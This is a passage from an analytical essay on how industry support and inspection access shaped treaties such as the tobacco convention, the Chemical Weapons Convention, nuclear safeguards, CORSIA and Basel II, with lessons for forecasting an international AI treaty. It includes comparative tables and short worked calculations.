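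The opponents then had a second chance to block the amendment, because it still needed ratification. The parties spent years arguing over how many ratifications it required, and it took effect only in December 2019, 24 years after they adopted it. Australia, Canada and Japan still hadn't accepted it. But the European Union had been applying the ban in its own law since the late 1990s, which limited the harm from the delay.

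### Why these treaties were possible

Most of the states in each negotiation had little to lose. Many countries had smokers but no international cigarette company, and many imported seeds or received waste without exporting either. Advocacy groups also helped them. The Framework Convention Alliance, a network of health groups, published bulletins at the tobacco talks to keep delegates and journalists informed, and Greenpeace tracked shipments of waste.

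Most importantly, a country could benefit from each treaty without every producer's cooperation. A higher cigarette tax in Thailand reduces smoking there whatever the United States does, although smuggling weakens the effect somewhat. A country can refuse genetically modified seeds at its border. The Basel Convention generally forbids its parties to trade hazardous waste with countries outside it, so an exporting country that doesn't join still has fewer places to send its waste legally.

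The United States stayed outside all three treaties.

| | What a member can do without the producers | Main price | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Tax, label and restrict cigarettes sold at home | No ban on cigarettes and no precedence over trade rules | Signed in 2004, never ratified |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Refuse modified seeds | Most grain shipments escape the consent procedure | Never signed |
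| Basel ban, 1995 | Refuse waste from richer countries | 24 years before it took effect | Signed the original convention in 1990, never ratified |

The United States did ratify the Montreal Protocol, which its largest CFC producer had agreed to in principle. Industry support may therefore be a better predictor of whether the industry's home state will join a treaty than of whether states will conclude one. Four cases are too few to establish this, and the Senate has declined to approve many treaties for reasons unrelated to industry. The United States did not join the tobacco convention despite Philip Morris's public sympathy for it, though that sympathy is a poor example of industry support given what the company was doing in private.

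A producer's home state can also join a treaty and then do little to implement it. *The FCTC Turns 10* notes that China ratified the tobacco convention in 2005 even though its cigarette industry is a state monopoly. More than a decade later, China still had no national law against smoking in indoor public places.

### The plastics talks

A large majority of states and an active campaign have not been enough to produce a treaty on plastic pollution. In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding agreement covering plastic from production to disposal, and gave themselves about two years. A large group of countries wants to limit production, but a smaller group of oil-producing states wants the treaty to focus on managing waste.

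Talks in South Korea that were meant to finalize a plastic pollution treaty failed in December 2024, and another attempt in Geneva collapsed in August 2025 after running past its deadline. The chair resigned that October. When 156 countries met in February 2026, Kuwait, Iran and Russia asked for more time to agree on a successor, Millard (2026) reported in *Chile's climate summit chief to lead plastic pollution treaty talks*. The others eventually forced a vote and elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat. Campaigners hoped that countries would now vote on the treaty too.

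Cordano still preferred consensus. In June he told The New Indian Express that production was "absolutely not" off the table (*Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*). By early December he had released a revised informal text that would exclude levels of plastic production from the treaty, although some of the wording remains in dispute. Ocean Conservancy, an American campaign group, called the text a disgrace (*A Gut Punch*). Other critics said it "reads like a wishlist from the US and Saudis" (SEJ, *New Plastics Treaty Doc ‘Reads Like A Wishlist For US And Saudis’*, 2026). The next full round is due in Nairobi in March 2027, when Cordano thinks a deal is possible (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026).

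The dispute over voting explains part of the difference between the plastics and tobacco negotiations. WHO's constitution allows two-thirds of its members to adopt a convention, so Germany and Russia knew that the others could go ahead without them. Oil-producing states have resisted voting on the substance of a plastics treaty. States adopted the Cartagena Protocol by consensus, so a consensus rule doesn't always let opponents block a treaty. But it does make the majority concede more to them, and on plastics the opponents want it to give up the limit on production, which the majority considers the main point of the treaty.

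The opponents are also harder to exclude. Negotiators could bar the oil and chemical lobbyists who have attended the plastics talks as observers, but they would still have to negotiate with Saudi Arabia, whose government depends on oil revenue. Rob Ralston of the University of Edinburgh, interviewed in Critical Takes' *Nearly half a billion tonnes of plastic* (2026), discusses how such a "petrochemical bloc" may weaken the treaty.

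Large buyers of plastic such as Nestlé, Unilever and PepsiCo have been asking for binding global rules through a business coalition since 2022, but more than four years later there is no treaty. This counts as a false alarm so far when estimating the likelihood ratio. It is also a reason to check whether the companies that support a treaty are the ones it would restrict most.

### Would an AI treaty without the United States be worth much?

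OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American. Other states have sometimes gone ahead without the United States, as they did with the Kyoto climate treaty, and sometimes given up, as with a protocol on biological weapons inspections. Whether an AI treaty would be useful without the United States depends on which danger it addresses.

Other countries could deal with some harms on their own territory, much as they do with cigarettes. They could require safety tests before a company sells a model to their citizens, or ban AI companions for children. An American developer would have to comply or give up those customers.

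But a rule about sales wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, whether in a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack or to build the next model. Suppose that American developers account for 70 per cent of the risk of a disaster that would affect every country. A treaty without the United States could then remove at most 30 per cent of the risk, and less if developers moved their work to America to escape it. The same reasoning applies to a treaty without China, using an estimate of Chinese developers' share of the risk.

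Other states might have more influence if they controlled what the developers need. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. A treaty could forbid its members to sell such equipment to countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members. But Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence and generally can't join United Nations treaties, and the Netherlands has mostly followed American policy on chip exports. The United States would also have many ways to retaliate.

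Forecasts about limits on training or self-improvement should focus on a treaty that includes the United States. The tobacco convention gives little reason to expect such a treaty over the companies' objections. If OpenAI and its competitors opposed the limits, they would need to persuade only a president to keep the United States out, or 34 of the 100 senators if the agreement went to the Senate as a treaty.

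## Inspection treaties and the companies to be inspected

An AI treaty that limited how developers train their models would probably need inspectors inside the offices and data centres of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Negotiators of three earlier agreements also had to plan inspections of private chemical, nuclear and biological plants. American chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules for the chemical treaty and then campaigned for it. West German and Japanese nuclear companies wanted strict limits on what inspectors could see, and their governments obtained them. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological agreement, and the United States rejected it.

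### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The ban is hard to enforce because ordinary factories can make the weapons. A manufacturer can turn thiodiglycol, a solvent in ballpoint-pen ink, into mustard agent in one step. Companies that handle such chemicals must therefore report what they make and, above certain quantities, admit inspectors from an international agency in The Hague.

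American chemical companies had not always favoured such agreements. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that part of the industry successfully lobbied the Senate not to approve the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam later persuaded the companies that military work could ruin their image.

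In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American chemical production capacity, began to support a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, they wanted to help shape a treaty rather than be handed a finished one, and they thought that opposing a ban would look terrible. A company could support a treaty for these good reasons without agreeing to let inspectors into its plants.

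The association's support became more specific over the next 13 years. Negotiators finished the text in early September 1992.

| The association's position | Date | Time before the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Supports negotiating a ban | 1978 | About 14 years |
| Board commits the industry to work for the treaty | October 1987 | Almost 5 years |
| Joins foreign associations in a public pledge at a conference in Canberra | September 1989 | 3 years |
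| Proposes wider inspections of chemical plants | June 1991 | 15 months |

In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts proposed random inspections at any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients. Negotiators had been concentrating on plants, mostly in Western countries, that made particular dual-use chemicals. Wider coverage would share the burden more fairly and make an inspection unlikely at any one plant. The American government liked the idea until it realised that inspectors might get into sensitive military sites. Its negotiators then narrowed the proposal to allow less access than the companies had offered.

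A forecaster who relied on the association's support in 1978 would have waited 14 years for a treaty. The 1991 proposal was a much better guide to timing, but by then governments had also revealed a lot about their intentions. In May 1991 President George H. W. Bush had promised to give up US chemical weapons once the treaty took effect, and had urged negotiators to finish within a year. The forecaster would have learned little from the companies about whether governments wanted a treaty, but she would have learned that the largest group of American plant owners was unlikely to fight over inspections, which were among the most difficult issues left.

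### What the chemical companies gained

Routine inspections take place only at sites that companies have declared. For a plant making important weapon ingredients with limited commercial use, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. For a plant making more common chemicals, they give 120 hours' notice and can stay for up to 24 hours. Many plants also have a facility agreement, which sets out where inspectors may go and what they may examine.

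The companies worried mainly about losing trade secrets. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a visitor might read the temperature and pressure of a process from an instrument panel or identify another product made with the same equipment from residue in a valve, and a skilled engineer could work out a good deal from the pipes. But the office concluded that inspections might increase the danger only slightly, because industrial spies already had many other ways to get the same information.

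The convention reduces the risk through managed access, under which the inspected side negotiates what inspectors may see. That side can cover sensitive equipment or withhold some records, but must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company, worried that a visitor could copy its process just by seeing the production line's layout and temperatures. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that officials would ask the company what it wanted to hide and write an agreement that kept inspectors away from it. This can work because inspectors need to establish only that a plant isn't making a banned chemical. For example, they can test a sample from a paint factory for a nerve agent without learning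 how the factory makes its paint.

The companies deserve only part of the credit for these protections. American negotiators often mentioned trade secrets, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered protecting military secrets a much greater problem in the talks.

Governments and companies also tried out the rules before adopting them. Iran submitted a paper on a national trial inspection in August 1990, and Australia reported on a trial at a chemical plant in February 1992, according to lists of documents from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty. Frederick Webber, president of the American manufacturers' association, told senators that the industry had put the procedures through "live fire tests over and over again". Those tests exposed the companies to some of the risk they said they would accept.

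### The Senate vote of April 1997

The Clinton administration withdrew the convention from the Senate in 1996 because conservative Republicans had raised so many objections. When senators returned to it the next spring, enough other countries had ratified for the convention to take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. Members would have to restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members, so American exporters would now lose business if the Senate rejected the convention. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, 53 chief executives warned that they stood to lose "hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales". This can't have motivated the companies' support in 1978, because there was no treaty then.

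The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, along with 29 of the 55 Republicans, according to the National Center for Public Policy Research's *How Each Senator Voted on the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997). It needed 67 votes, so it would have failed if eight of those Republicans had voted against it.

It is impossible to know whether the industry persuaded eight senators. The leading Republicans gave other reasons. Bob Dole, who had lost the 1996 presidential election to Clinton, said that 28 "clarifications" had won him back to the treaty, and Trent Lott, the majority leader, said that a letter from Clinton had persuaded him, according to The Spokesman-Review. In the letter, Clinton promised to withdraw from the convention if it ended up spreading chemical weapons, The Independent reported. Most of the prominent opponents quoted by the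 Acronym Institute, including the former defence secretary Dick Cheney, argued that nobody could verify or enforce the treaty.

The industry's support probably mattered more because it weakened the argument that the treaty would hurt American business. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, had to make that argument on behalf of smaller companies. He noted that the manufacturers' association had 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Webber answered that only about 200 sites would be subject to both reporting and inspections, and that most of them belonged to his members. Most inspections would therefore take place at companies that were asking for the treaty.

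The Senate approved the treaty on the condition that inspectors' samples stay in the United States for analysis, and a 1998 law allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. American companies can also turn inspectors away until officials obtain a warrant. If the United States joined an AI treaty, OpenAI would presumably have the same constitutional protection against searches.

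### Nuclear safeguards

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the details of its inspections, called safeguards, to later agreements between the IAEA and the states without nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had growing nuclear industries that would have to admit inspectors, while the treaty imposed no such duty on their American competitors. Companies in both countries feared that inspectors would steal their designs and interrupt their work, and that they would have to pay for the inspections.

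The West German government took up these fears and attached its own interpretations to the treaty, including on freedom of research and who has to prove a violation (U.S. Department of State, *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*). Its diplomat Werner Ungerer then took part in the IAEA committee that wrote a model safeguards agreement, which began work in June 1970 and held 82 sessions. States with large nuclear industries had a strong position because, as Ungerer explained in *Safeguards* (1971), they had signed the treaty but would ratify it only if they were satisfied with the inspections.

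They got much of what they wanted in the model agreement, usually called INFCIRC/153 after the IAEA circular that contains it. It normally confines routine inspectors to "strategic points" that the state and the agency choose together. It also caps the amount of inspection, limits the information a state must supply, protects commercial secrets and lets a state reject particular inspectors. The state keeps its own accounts of nuclear material and the agency checks them, which saves money. The United States and Britain also offered to put their civilian plants under safeguards, which helped answer the complaint that inspections would burden only their competitors.

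Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company attended many of the sessions and wrote about them alongside Ungerer. He thought that safeguards should "detect and thereby deter" and should not resemble spying or "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He wanted inspectors to treat each part of the nuclear industry as a closed block, measuring what went in and out without disturbing the company's secrets inside. The basic calculation is:

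material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50, ships 60 and has 88 left, 2 kg are missing. An inspector can find this out without understanding the company's process. But if a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

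West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, so their companies' position on inspections helped predict whether the two governments would join. It couldn't have predicted the treaty itself, because states had already finished the text.

The limits also applied to countries that had not asked for them. East Germany had no private nuclear companies to protect, but its 1972 agreement contains the same phrase about "certain strategic points" (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1972). Iraq accepted safeguards on the same model, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared.

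After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear complex that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. On those earlier visits, the inspectors had checked the declared material and found nothing missing, but the model agreement gave them no routine right to look inside the other buildings.

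The German and Japanese companies were only partly responsible for this gap. The model agreement also allowed special inspections, but the IAEA had never used them to search for a secret plant and had little intelligence about where to look. Many governments had also preferred a cheap, unintrusive system. But the companies' proposals had reinforced that preference, and a system that measured material at agreed points was bound to concentrate on countries with a lot of declared material, such as Germany and Japan. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. States can choose whether to accept it.

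An AI treaty could easily have the same weakness. If inspectors could visit only the data centres a government had declared, they might confirm that every declared chip was doing permitted work while a secret project continued elsewhere.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. In 1991 its members began to study whether they could verify compliance, and in 1994 they set up a group to negotiate an additional protocol. By 2001 the draft required states to declare certain laboratories and plants. Officials from a new agency would visit some of these sites at random, and states could request an investigation if they suspected a violation.

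The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main association of American drug companies, acknowledged that its members' technology could be used to make biological weapons. But it worried about the loss of trade secrets, unfair damage to companies' reputations and expensive new regulation. It wanted inspectors to presume companies innocent. During the talks, life-science associations sent a letter opposing random and routine visits, according to Seachrist. The associations would accept detailed declarations and "challenge" inspections, which a state requests when it suspects another of cheating.

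The associations conceded very little by accepting only challenge inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows these, and no state requested one in its first 25 years. But the associations argued, reasonably, that routine visits were unlikely to catch violators. A company can grow vaccine bacteria and anthrax in similar equipment, and it can clean that equipment before a visitor arrives. A visit might therefore fail to show whether a company was guilty.

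Drug companies didn't oppose every inspection treaty. PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. But that convention required much less of them. Senator Joe Biden said in his statement to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that plants making ordinary organic chemicals by biological processes were completely exempt.

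Drug companies also had more to lose from an inspection. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that each new drug that reached the market in the 1980s took an average of 12 years and about $194 million to develop, compared with 10 years and $25 million for a pesticide. A biological product can also be unusually easy to steal, because a competitor that obtained a few living cells of the production strain might be able to grow as many as it wanted.

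On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes. The talks collapsed, and the convention still had no inspectors 25 years later.

### Did the drug companies cause the rejection?

Explaining the government's rejection, Mahley said that the protocol would put confidential business information at risk. This was the companies' main objection, and they had been raising it for years. *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), a conference paper, compares the rejection with the approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. It argues that scientists once had considerable influence on American chemical weapons policy but had been losing it since the 1980s. If so, officials may have given more weight to the companies.

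But the government also had its own reasons to oppose the protocol. Mahley said that it wouldn't catch cheats and would endanger national security. The United States had a large biodefence programme, and six weeks later the New York Times reported that some of its projects were secret and came close to what the convention forbids. Officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls. President George W. Bush's administration was generally sceptical of international agreements, and had already rejected the Kyoto climate treaty that March.

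The chemical case suggests that the American government might well have rejected the protocol even if the drug companies had welcomed visits. In 1991 chemical companies offered wider inspections, and the government cut the offer back to protect its military sites. Ten years later it would probably have been at least as protective of its biological defence laboratories. The drug companies' opposition did make the rejection easier to defend at home.

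### Access as a test

The table compares the three agreements.

| | Chemical | Nuclear | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's position on access | Proposed wider inspections, with protection for secrets | Accepted inspections at agreed points | Opposed random and routine visits |
| Possible harm from disclosure | Loss of process details, which companies can often hide | Loss of plant designs, and disruption | Loss of a valuable strain, and damage to reputation |
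| Telling forbidden work from permitted work | Fairly easy with a sample | Fairly easy at declared sites | Hard, because it often depends on intent |
| Result | In force since 1997, with the United States | Wide membership, but a serious gap until the 1990s | Rejected by the United States in 2001 |

None of the three industries opposed the general aim. Drug companies didn't want biological weapons, and chemical companies didn't want nerve gas. A forecaster would have got the same answer from all three industries by asking whether they supported a ban, so that answer couldn't have helped predict which agreement would succeed. It would have been more useful to ask whether the companies would let inspectors visit their plants routinely.

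A company's position on access to its own sites is better evidence of a treaty's prospects than its support for a treaty in general. Access can harm the company even if its competitors are inspected too. The company also knows better than outsiders what an inspector could steal from it and whether a visit could prove that it was following the rules.

Three cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, and the nature of the technology probably influenced both companies and governments. Chemical companies could accept inspections more easily because a simple test could clear them, and the same test made the treaty more attractive to governments. A forecaster who had already accounted for the technology would learn less from the companies' position.

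AI has some features of each technology. Inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count plutonium. But a company can use the same chips to make a model safer or to build a more dangerous successor, and inspectors may find it hard to tell which without studying the company's code and experiments. A trained model is also as easy to steal as a strain of bacteria, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the product. Managed access could reduce this risk by letting inspectors run tests on the company's computers and leave without a copy, although they would still learn something about its methods.

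OpenAI accepted the idea of international inspections in 2023 but didn't say what the inspectors could see. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised embedded evaluators, but these are very different from an inspectorate backed by foreign governments. Neither company has said publicly whether it would let inspectors from such a body, including Chinese inspectors, examine its training code or test its unreleased models.

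## Industry-backed agreements that proved weak

American chemical companies backed inspections of their own plants, and the treaty they supported has had working inspectors since 1997. Diamond dealers, airlines and banks gave similar support to international rules, but the rules governments wrote for them demanded much less than the chemical treaty. Much of the shipping industry later backed a stricter rule than any of those three, but governments had not adopted it as of early December 2026.

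An agreement can be weak in three ways:

- **Obligations.** It requires no more than the companies would have done without it.
- **Verification.** Nobody independent can check whether they comply.
- **Penalties.** A company or country that breaks the rules loses little or nothing.

Weak obligations are easy to overlook because nearly everyone meets them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point about treaties in general in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). If a treaty caps an industry's emissions at 100 and the industry would have emitted 95 anyway, the industry will comply fully even though the treaty has not reduced emissions.

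### Conflict diamonds

During the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. In 1998 the campaign group Global Witness exposed the Angolan trade, which alarmed De Beers, the seller of most of the world's uncut diamonds. The industry estimated that these "conflict diamonds" made up about 4 per cent of world production. Giving them up would have cost De Beers fairly little, but a consumer boycott would have threatened sales of the other 96 per cent. De Beers also had a commercial reason to want rebel supplies shut out, because it had spent heavily on keeping surplus stones off the market.

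Governments, companies and campaigners first met in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000, and the Kimberley Process took effect in January 2003. Its members certify that each shipment of uncut diamonds they export is free of conflict diamonds, and they trade only with other members. It isn't a treaty, so each member carries it out through its own laws.

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as those that rebel movements use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Diamonds that a government's own soldiers seize by force therefore don't count. In late 2008 the Zimbabwean army killed more than 200 people while taking control of the Marange diamond fields, according to Human Rights Watch. Kimberley members restricted exports from Marange for a time but approved them in November 2011. Global Witness, which had helped found the scheme, left it the next month.

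De Beers had promised in 2000 not to sell diamonds from rebel groups, so the Kimberley Process certification scheme added little to its obligations. The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone also ended in 2002, before the scheme began, which makes it hard to say how much the certificates achieved. Members verify compliance mainly by reviewing one another, on visits that the host country has agreed to. Expulsion is a real penalty because it cuts a country off from most legal buyers, and the Republic of Congo was expelled in 2004 after it couldn't explain where its exports came from. But members decide by consensus, so one member determined to protect a country can usually block its expulsion.

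### Carbon credits for airlines

In 2012 the European Union began charging airlines for the emissions of flights to and from Europe. The United States, China and India objected, and the EU soon suspended the charge for flights that began or ended outside Europe. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents most of the world's large airlines, then asked for a single global scheme to replace regional charges. In 2016 the UN's aviation agency adopted one, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA).

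Airlines don't have to reduce their own emissions under CORSIA. They buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere, such as replacing polluting cooking stoves. In the current phase, the number an airline owes depends on how far the whole industry exceeds a baseline:

credits owed = airline's emissions × (industry's emissions − baseline) ÷ industry's emissions

Governments first set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020. The pandemic then grounded most flights in 2020, which would have lowered that average to roughly 70 per cent of the 2019 level, so governments used 2019 alone for the first three years. Air traffic stayed below its 2019 level, so no airline owed any credits from 2021 to 2023.

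Since 2024 the baseline has been 85 per cent of 2019 emissions. If the industry emits the same amount as in 2019, an airline owes credits for 15 per cent of its emissions, or 150,000 credits for a million tonnes. Credits sell for about $12 to $13, according to the Reuters report *First global airline emissions scheme faces 'a litmus test'* (2026), so the airline would pay less than $2 per tonne emitted. The consultancy Roland Berger estimated that credits for three years of flying would cost airlines $3.6 billion to $9 billion at $20 to $50 each, or 5 to 12 per cent of their forecast profits for 2026, as reported in World Journal's *合格碳權供不應求 全球航空業減排面臨窘境*. At today's price they would cost about 3 per cent of those profits.

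CORSIA does better on verification. Outside auditors check airlines' emissions, and the rules on credits are so strict that only about 5 per cent of older credits qualify, by one trading house's estimate. This has created a shortage. In October, IATA counted about 43 million usable credits against projected demand of about 200 million, according to Centre for Aviation's *IATA reports offsetting demand of up to 214m tonnes of CO2* (2026).

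Credits cost more than $20 early this year and fell to $9.45 on 1 July (S&P Global's *韩国投资证券称，韩国航空公司倾向通过中介采购CORSIA配额，价格是核心考量* (2026)), although a shortage that large would normally push the price up. Airlines have until the end of January 2028 to buy credits, and analysts expect the price to rise. But airlines may also doubt that falling short will bring severe penalties. Each country sets its own penalties, and ten years after governments adopted the scheme, Britain is still consulting on a proposed £100 a tonne.

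About 130 countries have volunteered for the current phase, which binds their airlines. In a press release from Xpansiv, which runs an exchange for the credits, IATA's chief economist said China, India and Brazil will join in 2027, when the scheme becomes mandatory for most large aviation markets and covers about 86 per cent of international aviation emissions. The regional charge that airlines wanted to escape may return. According to Centre for Aviation's *IATA* (2026), the European Commission has proposed to widen its own scheme from 2029, and the UN agency has warned that airlines could pay twice for the same emissions.

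### Banks' own risk models

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets standards for how much capital banks should hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The committee's standards aren't legally binding until countries put them into law. Its basic rule is:

minimum capital = 8 per cent × loan × risk weight

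Under the first Basel standard, of 1988, an ordinary mortgage had a risk weight of 50 per cent, so a bank needed €8,000 of capital for a mortgage of €200,000. Basel II, issued in 2004, let large banks estimate the risk with their own models. If a bank's model produced a weight of 15 per cent, the bank needed only €2,400 for the same mortgage and could lend more against each euro of capital.

The Institute of International Finance, an association of large international banks, had campaigned for internal models. In *From Failure to Failure* (2012), the political scientist Ranjit Lall argued that these banks gained at the expense of smaller ones and of banks in developing countries, which mostly couldn't afford such models. He argued that this happened largely because the large banks learned of the committee's plans early and influenced the proposals before their competitors got involved. Figures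 published by American regulators in 2005 support his claim about who gained. The 26 institutions they surveyed estimated that the new method would reduce minimum capital by 15.5 per cent overall and by 26 per cent at the median institution.

Kevin Young studied the same bank lobbying in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) and found that it often failed. The committee refused, for example, to let banks use models of their whole loan portfolios. Supervisors also had their own reason to change the first standard, since banks had learned to exploit its crude risk weights.

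Basel II can't have caused most of the lending behind the financial crisis of 2008. European banks began using its most advanced methods only that January, and American commercial banks weren't using them yet. But the early results were discouraging. In the summer of 2007 British regulators allowed Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, to calculate its capital requirements with its own models, and it raised its interim dividend by 30 per cent. Within three months depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. Bear Stearns, an American investment bank that calculated its capital by Basel II's method under a separate programme, still met the standard when it collapsed in March 2008. Thin capital was only part of the problem, because both banks ran out of cash, and Basel II set no minimum for how much they had to hold.

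### Does a weak start matter?

Governments can tighten a modest rule once it exists, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. Of the three agreements, Basel II is the best example. In 2010 the Basel Committee raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 per cent. It also introduced a limit that ignores risk weights. In 2017 it decided that a bank's models could not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of what the standard method would give. But it took a financial crisis to produce these changes, and Lall argued that large banks had weakened the 2010 standard too.

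CORSIA is harder to judge. Its baseline is lower than in 2021, and it will cover more countries next year, but the baseline is still higher than the original formula would have given. Members of the Kimberley Process have repeatedly failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds. A wider definition needs the consent of the governments it would affect. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the definition didn't cover Russian diamonds, although the Russian state part-owns the company that mines most of them.

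### The shipping framework

In April 2025, 63 members of the UN's International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted to approve the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to charge ships for their greenhouse-gas emissions, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. The framework was stronger than CORSIA on all three measures. According to the IMO (2025), ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 per cent of international shipping's carbon dioxide, would have had to cut their emissions per unit of energy. Ships that missed their targets would have had to buy "remedial units", initially at $100 or $380 a tonne depending on how far they missed. A CORSIA credit costs an airline about an eighth of the lower price. The framework would also have been binding, because it would have amended a convention on ship pollution. The relevant annex of that convention has 108 parties, which have 97 per cent of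 the world's merchant fleet by tonnage.

The main shipping associations wanted the IMO Net-Zero Framework. A week before the vote on adoption, they repeated their "strong support" in the World Shipping Council's *Global shipping industry reaffirms support for the IMO Net Zero Framework* (2025) and warned that without it they would face "a growing patchwork of unilateral regulations". But a group of companies with more than 1,200 ships had demanded "fundamental amendments" in Major Shipping Entities' *Grave concern about the IMO NZF as currently defined* (2025). The industry's support was still broader than what DuPont and its American allies offered before the Montreal Protocol, and it was for a finished text.

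The United States opposed the framework from the start. Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*, called it a global carbon tax and warned other members that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate". In October, days before the vote, the administration said it might punish countries that supported the framework with measures including sanctions on officials, extra port fees and visa restrictions for crews, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025). Adoption would have required a two-thirds majority, but postponement needed only a simple majority. On 17 October members voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The shipping associations were willing to accept the charge,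 but they couldn't protect small countries from American port fees.

The industry's support then softened. In April 2026 seven associations asked governments to "consider all options to achieve a global agreement", in a statement that did not mention the framework by name (MarineLink, *Shipping Industry Reaffirms Support for IMO-Led GHG Pathway*, 2026). By the time talks resumed in London on 30 November, 107 shipping organisations were calling for an alternative that drew on competing proposals (Schuler, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*, 2026). The associations had wanted a single global rule more than they wanted this framework, and they were willing to accept a milder rule once the framework looked unlikely to pass.

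The London meeting didn't adopt the framework. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reported that delegates approved a different text in the closing plenary as the basis for further talks. This text replaces the two sets of targets with a single set that would later split in two, but gives no figures and no date for the split. It also includes an option to let companies that miss their targets invest in green shipping projects, possibly for a return, instead of paying into a fund. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, noted that the outcome still depended on the committee approving its report on 4 December, and that the original framework technically remained under consideration.

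IMO members will meet again in April 2027. Any substantive change must circulate among governments for six months before they can adopt it, the IMO's secretary-general said in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026), so the rules can't take effect before 2029. In the summer of 2025 the rules had a finished text, a large majority, a date for adoption and an industry asking for them, but a forecaster would have been wrong to think the industry's support made up for American opposition.

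### Telling strong rules from weak ones

The table compares the three weak agreements with the two stronger ones that industries supported at least in principle.

| | What companies had to do | Who checks | Cost of breaking the rules or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Cut CFCs by half in industrialised countries | Governments report production and trade | Trade restrictions on non-members |
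| Chemical Weapons Convention | Report chemicals and admit inspectors | International inspectors | Trade restrictions on non-members |
| Kimberley Process | Avoid diamonds that De Beers had already given up | Other members, on agreed visits | Expulsion, if members reach consensus |
| CORSIA | Buy credits above a baseline close to current emissions | Auditors hired by the airlines | Left to each country |
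| Basel II | Hold capital based partly on their own estimates | National supervisors, using banks' data | Left to each country |

The best warning was how little a rule required beyond what companies were already doing, which anyone could measure before it took effect. More than two years before Bear Stearns collapsed, American regulators had published an estimate that capital requirements would fall. Kimberley's definition of conflict diamonds left out government abuses from the beginning. The pandemic made CORSIA weaker than planned, but even the 2016 version let airlines emit as much as they liked if they bought credits.

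A company's wish to avoid a stricter law is a less useful warning sign of a weak agreement. Airlines backed CORSIA to escape European charges, but DuPont also preferred the Montreal Protocol to a faster phase-out under American law, and the protocol halved the use of the CFCs DuPont made. Relying on companies for data is not always a bad sign either. The chemical industry counted its own CFCs, but governments could check the tonnage against trade records, whereas supervisors had no comparable way to check a bank's estimate of how many borrowers would default.

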